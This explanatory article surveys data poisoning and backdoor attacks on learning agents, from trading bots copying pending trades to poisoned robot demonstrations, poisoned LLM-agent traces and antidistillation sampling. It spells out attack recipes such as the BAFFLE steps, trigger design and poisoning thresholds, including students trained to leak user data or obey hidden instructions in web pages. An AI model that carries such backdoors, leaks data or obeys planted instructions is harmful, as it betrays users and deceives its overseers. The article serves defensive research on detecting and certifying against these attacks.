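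By these averages, the harness does better than trusting the adviser if more than about 32 percent of advisers are malicious, and the warning does better if more than about 46 percent are. These estimates are rough because the study used only 24 cases. They also give every failure equal weight, although installing a virus does far more harm than missing a bargain. One virus that the researchers collected for the web task wiped the operating system of their test machine.

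The harness rejects so much good advice because of how its formula calculates trust. Trust starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + v²/4 after one suggestion with a positive rating v. A typical helpful suggestion, with a rating of 0.54, raises trust to only 0.57. When the agent's ability score is 0.7, which is close to the models' average success rate, the harness follows a first suggestion only if its rating is above 0.89. The shopping and coding tasks end after one choice, so trust cannot rise further.

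With more steps, the same formula can set trust too high. After five suggestions rated 0.54, trust is 0.79. If the agent then rates the adviser's next suggestion at −0.47, trust falls only to 0.74. That is still above 0.7, so the harness follows the suggestion even though the agent has just judged it harmful. The study did not test this kind of betrayal, because its advisers were either helpful or malicious throughout. A simple fix would be to reject any action with a clearly negative rating, whoever recommends it.

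The agents in these tasks could not have learned from a mistake in time, because a single wrong purchase, merged change or infected page ended the attempt. An agent that kept a record of its advisers across tasks could avoid being misled twice by the same one, but it would still suffer the first loss.

### Bots that copy pending trades

Some trading bots seem to avoid this problem by testing each action before they copy it. On Ethereum, a transaction often waits in public view for several seconds before it becomes part of the blockchain. A bot can look for one that seems profitable, replace the sender's address with its own, and run the copy in a private simulation of the blockchain. If the simulation shows a profit, the bot submits its copy with a higher fee so that it runs before the original.

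An Ethereum transaction either completes in full or is cancelled in full, which gives the bot a further safeguard. It can include a condition that cancels the copy unless the bot ends with more money than it started with, so a failed copy costs only the fee. For a trade that begins and ends within one transaction, this protects the bot better than any track record could.

The protection depends on how closely the simulation matches the real trade. A simulation uses the state of the blockchain at one moment, and another transaction can change that state before the copy runs. The condition may also measure the wrong thing. If the profit is in a token that only its creator can sell, the bot's balance goes up but it has gained nothing it can spend. And if the bot has to buy in one transaction and sell in another, the purchase can go through without the sale. A bot's past success is little evidence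 that it is safe from these dangers, since a single large bait can cost more than the bot has earned from a thousand small trades.

*US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post in November 2026, covers the prosecution of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. Prosecutors alleged that in April 2023, after months of planning, the brothers used a bait-and-switch to lure trading bots on Ethereum and took $25 million in 12 seconds. The scheme exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, a program used by most of Ethereum's validators, who check transactions before they enter the blockchain. A bot that simulates a trade under the normal rules will not detect a flaw in the software that delivers the trade to the blockchain.

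The brothers' lawyers argued that this was a legitimate trading strategy. A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025, and on November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men. She found no evidence that they had made a material misrepresentation, which the fraud charges required, and noted that they had not traded on a regulated market whose rules forbade such conduct. She did not decide whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws the prosecutors had not invoked. But the ruling suggests that a bot's owner cannot count on fraud law if the bot copies a trade that nobody asked it to copy.

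## How few false demonstrations are enough

An agent that learns from stored demonstrations gets no feedback during training, not even late feedback. Behavioural cloning only adjusts the agent's policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s. Suppose that in ten recordings of the same bend, the driver brakes nine times and accelerates once. The best-fitting policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, even if the acceleration ended in a crash.

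Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* why developers train agents on demonstrations alone. Letting an agent experiment can be dangerous, and it can be hard to define a reward for every situation in driving or medicine. But without a reward, the agent has no way to detect a bad demonstration, so it treats every demonstration as correct.

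### What an attacker can change

An attacker who can edit the recordings can replace good actions with bad ones and, if the recordings include rewards, give the bad actions falsely high rewards. The attacker can also leave every action unchanged and add only a trigger, a cue that later switches on behaviour planted by the poisoning. Poisoning that leaves the actions correct is called clean-label, and behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears is called a backdoor.

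Clean-label poisoning is the hardest case for anyone trying to detect fabricated records from behaviour. The demonstrator really is skilled and every recorded action is one a good driver would take, so someone who studied only the demonstrator's behaviour would find nothing wrong.

### A red square on the racetrack

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated racing game. The driver sees a 96-by-96-pixel image and can accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The demonstrations came from a software agent trained to drive well by reinforcement learning.

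The researchers took 5 percent of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, which was 2.31 percent of all the data. They painted a red square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of each, covering about 0.1 percent of the image. They also tried a less conspicuous square of random noise, which was identical in every image. The table shows the average reward in ordinary driving and how often the policy accelerated on images with the square.

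| Patch in the training data | Ordinary reward | Accelerates when it sees the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 31% |
| Red square | 839 | 96% |
| Noise square | 837 | 80% |

A developer who tested the poisoned policies on the track would see no meaningful difference in reward. The attack works because every training image with a red square is paired with acceleration, so the square predicts the action perfectly. No image shows the square on a bend where the driver brakes, so the policy has no examples of which cue to follow when the square appears but the road requires braking.

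The damage depends on when the trigger appears, since accelerating on a straight road is harmless. In one test, the attacker could add the patch to only 100 images per drive. When the red square appeared at random moments, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795. In a second version, the attacker waited until the policy assigned almost all its probability to an action other than accelerating. There is often only one right action at such moments, as in a sharp bend. With this timing, the red square lowered the average reward to about −4,700, although results varied widely between drives, and the noise square lowered it from 858 to 577.

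Hiding the trigger makes the attack only a little more difficult. Anyone who looks through the images can spot a bright red square. The noise square is harder to see, but it reached nearly full control only when it appeared in 20 to 25 percent of the acceleration images. A third patch slightly brightened the pixels beneath it, which can look like a change in lighting, and it achieved 88 percent control with 5 percent of those images. Making the patch larger than about 5 by 5 pixels brought no further benefit.

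This was one simple game, and the attacker could edit the camera image while the car was driving. A physical object can also serve as a trigger. *TMT* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a real robot with a backdoor was told to put a carrot in a pot. It normally did so, but when an eggplant was also on the table, it picked up a knife instead.

### Redirecting a whole task

Making a robot do a different task is harder than making a car accelerate, because the robot has to take many correct steps in a row. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They poisoned 1 percent of the demonstrations, or five out of 500. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task 86.4 percent of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it completed its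 proper task 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 97.6 percent for a model trained on clean data.

These figures overstate what someone can achieve just by contributing five bad recordings to a shared collection, because the attacker in this study also controlled the training. The attacker adjusts the colours, position and size of the trigger object to suit the model, then trains one set of added weights on the honest demonstrations and another on the five poisoned ones, and merges the two. Training the sets separately prevents the honest majority from overwriting what the model learns from the poisoned demonstrations.

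Two earlier attacks mixed the poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training, which is closer to what an outside contributor could do. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, they succeeded 7.6 and 14.8 percent of the time on the same tasks, and never more than 36 percent across the models and tasks tested. A few percent of poisoned data can be enough to plant a single action, but a long sequence seems to require more data or more control over training.

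### False rewards

Offline reinforcement learning also uses stored recordings, but these include the reward that followed each action. The agent tries to learn which actions lead to the most reward in the long run. Accurate rewards would help it recognise bad demonstrations, but it can't check the recorded rewards because it never receives them itself.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, showed how an attacker can use this without access to the environment or the training:

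1. Train an agent on the data to collect as little reward as possible. This agent learns which actions do the most harm.
2. Select 10 percent of the records and add the trigger to the situations in them.
3. Replace the action in each of these records with the one the bad agent would choose.
4. Replace the reward with one higher than 75 percent of the rewards in the original data. Using the very highest reward each time would look suspicious.

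The bad agent is needed because the recordings usually come from fairly competent agents, so even the actions with the lowest recorded rewards may not be very harmful.

The researchers tested nine learning algorithms on three simulated robots and a simulated car. Without the trigger, poisoned agents performed only 3.4 percent worse on average than clean ones. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive time steps, performance fell by 63, 54 and 65 percent for the robots and by 47 percent for the car.

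One of the nine algorithms was behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards. Its performance still fell by about 60 percent on average, because the attack also changes the actions. The false rewards matter for the other algorithms, which might otherwise learn that the planted actions are bad.

Later studies found that such attacks can work with less poisoned data but do not always succeed. *CS-GBA* (2026) selects the most influential records and poisons 5 percent of the data instead of 10. *UBA-ORL* (2026) repeated the BAFFLE attack on six combinations of task and algorithm, and the backdoor appeared in five but had no effect in the sixth. The same study presents a backdoor that activates when a developer later removes the influence of some training data, a process called unlearning. A developer who tests an agent only before unlearning could miss it.

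### Poisoned records of AI agents at work

Developers of language-model agents increasingly have a strong model, the teacher, carry out tasks, and then train a cheaper student model on the teacher's traces, which are records of what it saw and did at each step. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such traces so that the student would send a user's private data to an outside server when it saw a harmless-looking piece of text.

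In their customer service tasks, the researchers began with 4,000 successful samples. The number of poisoned samples made a sudden difference:

| Poisoned samples | Tasks in which the student leaked data after seeing the trigger |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1% |
| 100 | 97% |

On web tasks, with about 45,000 samples, the backdoor first had some effect at 225 poisoned samples (0.5 percent of the data) and worked 99.1 percent of the time at 454 (1 percent). A developer who sees that a small amount of poison does nothing therefore cannot conclude that a slightly larger amount is safe.

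Larger student models were not safer. With 200 poisoned samples, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47 percent of the customer service tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion leaked it in over 99 percent. The wording of the trigger mattered more than model size. On web tasks with 5 percent poisoned data, a natural-sounding trigger of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) worked 98 percent of the time, while a string of random codes of the same length worked 8 percent of the time.

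The planted action is hard to notice partly because the student still finishes its task. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which studies coding agents, distinguishes harmful actions that run alongside the task from those that make it impossible, such as deleting the files the agent is working on. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, it obeyed 69 percent of the time but completed only 5 percent of its tasks, so anyone watching its success rate with the trigger present would notice.

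The attacker does not need access to the training data. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and in the output of a tool that the teacher used. The teacher obeyed some of them, and its harmful actions became part of the traces. On the web tasks, the traces also had to pass a check by two language models that described each trace's goal and judged its quality. After training, students obeyed the same hidden instructions in 100 percent of customer service tasks and 92 percent of web tasks, compared with 17 and 41 percent without this training.

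*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, argues that the data developers use to turn a language model into an agent are usually private and safe, and that attackers have a better chance with the public web text used earlier in training. It therefore studies documents that state the attacker's rule in ordinary prose instead of demonstrating it. But developers can still fill a private collection with traces from public websites, in which case keeping it private does not stop the attack that Boisvert and colleagues describe.

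### When the model's owner poisons the traces

The owner of a good model may also want imitators to fail. Companies can train a cheap rival on a leading model's answers and written reasoning, which is called distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the owner to alter the reasoning so that models trained on it learn poorly. The owner's model can still solve the problems, but the record of how it solved them is meant not to help imitators.

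A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The method raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student trained on them:

1. Take a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student, and calculate which change to its weights would most quickly make it worse at, say, mathematics.
2. Make a copy of the stand-in with its weights shifted slightly in that direction.
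3. Before the teacher writes each token, compare the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible token. Tokens that the worse version prefers are the ones likely to push a student in the wrong direction.
4. Multiply the teacher's probability for each token by exp(λΔ), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and draw the next token. Here Δ measures how much the worse version prefers the token, and λ sets the strength of the effect.

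If the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 percent and the method doubles the weight of the second, the weights become 60 and 80, and the second token's probability rises to 57 percent. A token that makes no sense in context might go from 0.001 to 0.002 percent, which is still negligible. The teacher can therefore often keep its output sensible while making it less instructive.

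The teacher also makes more mistakes. In tests on mathematics problems, the researchers increased the effect until students were less accurate than before they copied the teacher. At that point, the teacher's own accuracy was about 70 percent. When the researchers instead made the teacher's output more random until the students did equally badly, the teacher's accuracy dropped to 20 percent.

Later studies examined how this affects ordinary users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the altered reasoning often contains nonsense words, bad grammar and loops. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found some correct answers with reasoning that was incoherent or mixed several languages. Such text is less useful to readers, and an imitator could recognise and discard it.

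Both studies propose methods that leave the reasoning more readable. Others change the text afterwards. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) edits the reasoning after the teacher reaches its answer, which protects the answer's accuracy. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning to be harder for students to learn from but keeps its information for human readers.

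Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger objection in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. After copying the teacher, a serious competitor would continue training the student with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. After reinforcement learning, students of the first two teachers did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than a model that had skipped the copying. Only the strongest version did lasting harm to the student, and no customer would want a teacher that had lost 86 percent of its performance.

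The student model in this test had only half a billion parameters, and the researchers tried only one of the methods. Still, the result makes it doubtful that an owner can stop a determined imitator with this kind of poisoning. Javaheri and colleagues also found that copying can work even when the owner shows only a summary of the reasoning, because a weak model can expand the summary into something similar enough to train on.

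### Why an honest majority is not enough

The simplest defences against poisoning assume that most demonstrations are honest. Suppose 100 drivers record the steering angle for a bend where 10 degrees is right. If each record is off by about 2 degrees at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by only 0.2 degrees. But if an attacker replaces three records with −90 degrees, the average falls to about 7.

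The median-of-means method deals with this by splitting the records at random into, say, ten groups of ten, averaging each group and taking the median of the ten averages. Three false records can spoil at most three groups, so the median stays close to 10.

Liu, Tang and colleagues protect behavioural cloning against corrupted data by splitting the demonstrations into random batches and learning from the batch with the median result. In a test with a simulated one-legged robot, their method's performance barely changed with up to 20 percent of the data corrupted, while ordinary cloning failed badly. Their theorem holds even if an attacker changes anything in the corrupted records, as long as these make up less than half of the data.

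With a trigger, a few false records can change what an agent does even when most of the records are correct. Suppose a self-driving car learns from 1,000 records of red lights, 30 of which show the car accelerating. The table compares the case where those 30 are random mistakes with the case where an attacker has also put a sticker on the traffic light in each of them.

| | Brakes, no sticker | Accelerates, no sticker | Brakes, sticker | Accelerates, sticker |
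|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 970 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted trigger | 970 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If the 30 false records are random mistakes, the car is trained on 970 records of braking and 30 of accelerating in the same situation, so it learns that braking is far more likely to be right. If those 30 records all show a red light with a sticker, the car can fit all 1,000 records by braking at ordinary red lights and accelerating at those with a sticker. Genuine records make up 97 percent of the total, but every record with a sticker is false, so averaging the sticker records gives the attacker's answer.

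Median of means might still remove the false records by chance, because they are hard to predict at first and could make their batches stand out. But the theorem does not guarantee this. It limits the average error over situations the honest expert encounters, and the expert never encounters the sticker. Clean-label records are even less likely to stand out, because their actions are correct.

### Guarantees and what they cost

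Some defences prove a limit on the damage a given amount of poisoning can do. *COPA* (2022) was the first to do this for offline reinforcement learning in general. It trains separate policies on separate parts of the data and combines their decisions. Suppose 50 policies vote on whether to turn left or right, and left wins 40 to 10. Each poisoned recording can affect only one policy, so with 14 of them left would still win by at least 26 to 24.

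Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead add random noise during training, so that no small group of records can change the result much. An agent trained on poisoned data will get an average total reward of at least e^(−ε)(J − bδ), where J is the average for an agent trained on clean data, b is the highest possible reward, and ε and δ measure how much the poisoned records can influence training. If J is 16, ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the guaranteed reward is about 9.7. More poisoning increases ε and lowers the guarantee.

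In the video game Freeway, this method guarantees at least half of the reward when up to 7.17 percent of the recorded games are poisoned. In Breakout, the limit is 2.05 percent. COPA's limits are about 0.008 percent in both, but the comparison is rough because COPA's guarantee applies to particular shortened games. The noise also makes the agent play worse when no games are poisoned. With one learning algorithm, the average score fell from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9 in Freeway, and from 385 to between 268 and 367 in Breakout, depending on the amount of noise.

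A guarantee about the average reward in ordinary play does not cover play with a trigger. But the method can also guarantee that poisoning has not changed the agent's action in a single situation, which could be one with a trigger. In Breakout, this second guarantee held on average against 3 to 22 poisoned games out of 3,648, or at most 0.6 percent. Several of the attacks described above used more, between 1 and 2.5 percent.

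### Filters and further training

Filtering works only if poisoned records look different from honest ones. Boisvert and colleagues tested four filters, all language models designed to detect harmful content. When the researchers poisoned the traces directly, no filter caught more than 8 percent of the bad samples. The filter with the highest detection rate also flagged 52 percent of the harmless customer service samples, apparently because these contain addresses and card numbers. The filters judged each step on its own, but sending an address to a server can be a normal part of a task or theft, depending on what the user asked for.

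Hidden instructions in web pages were easier to detect. The best filter caught 69 percent of the 1,242 poisoned web samples with no false alarms, which would leave about 380. Boisvert and colleagues note that this is more than the 225 at which their other web attack began to work. But that attack became reliable only at 454, and they did not train a student on the filtered data, so the filter may have weakened the hidden-instruction attack considerably.

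A filter can also act while the agent is running. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence that blanks out parts of the camera image that influence the robot but are irrelevant to its task. This suits a trigger in an unused part of the workspace, but an adaptive adversary could put the trigger on the object the robot has to pick up.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further on clean data, but this does not work reliably. In the BAFFLE study, it improved performance in the presence of the trigger by at most 8 percent on average. Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean samples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90 percent of the time. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more varied results, with later training sometimes erasing a backdoor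 and sometimes weakening it, redirecting it or leaving it intact. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot easily tell which has happened.

Many of these backdoors were also unusually strong to begin with. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that BadAgent, an early attack on language-model agents that also survived clean training, needed at most 500 malicious examples. But those examples made up half the training data in its main experiments.

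Reinforcement learning did not help either. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a poisoned agent for completing 200 clean tasks. Its success rate rose from 35 to 45 percent, but it still leaked data 99.6 percent of the time when the trigger appeared. In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, the same kind of training did repair students that had copied bad reasoning, probably because bad reasoning leads to wrong answers, which earn no reward. The backdoor never reduced the reward of Boisvert's agent, because the trigger did not appear during this training and the reward measured only whether the agent finished its task.

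### Knowing who collected the data

Records of who collected each demonstration help against some of these attacks. If a camera signs each image as it is taken, a developer can detect a red square that was edited in later. But the signature would not reveal a real sticker that was on the traffic light at the time. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, warns that provenance does not by itself show that a system's behaviour is safe.

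A developer can also use these records to limit how much any one person contributes. In the customer service tests, the attack became reliable at 100 poisoned samples. If each contributor could supply at most 20, an attacker would need at least five accounts.

Such a limit doesn't help when the developer's own teacher picks up hidden instructions from a website. To prepare for that case, the developer can record which pages and tools the teacher used for each trace. If someone later discovers that a page was malicious, the developer can remove every trace that involved it. It is then safest to retrain the student from the original model, because further training of the poisoned student may leave the backdoor in place.
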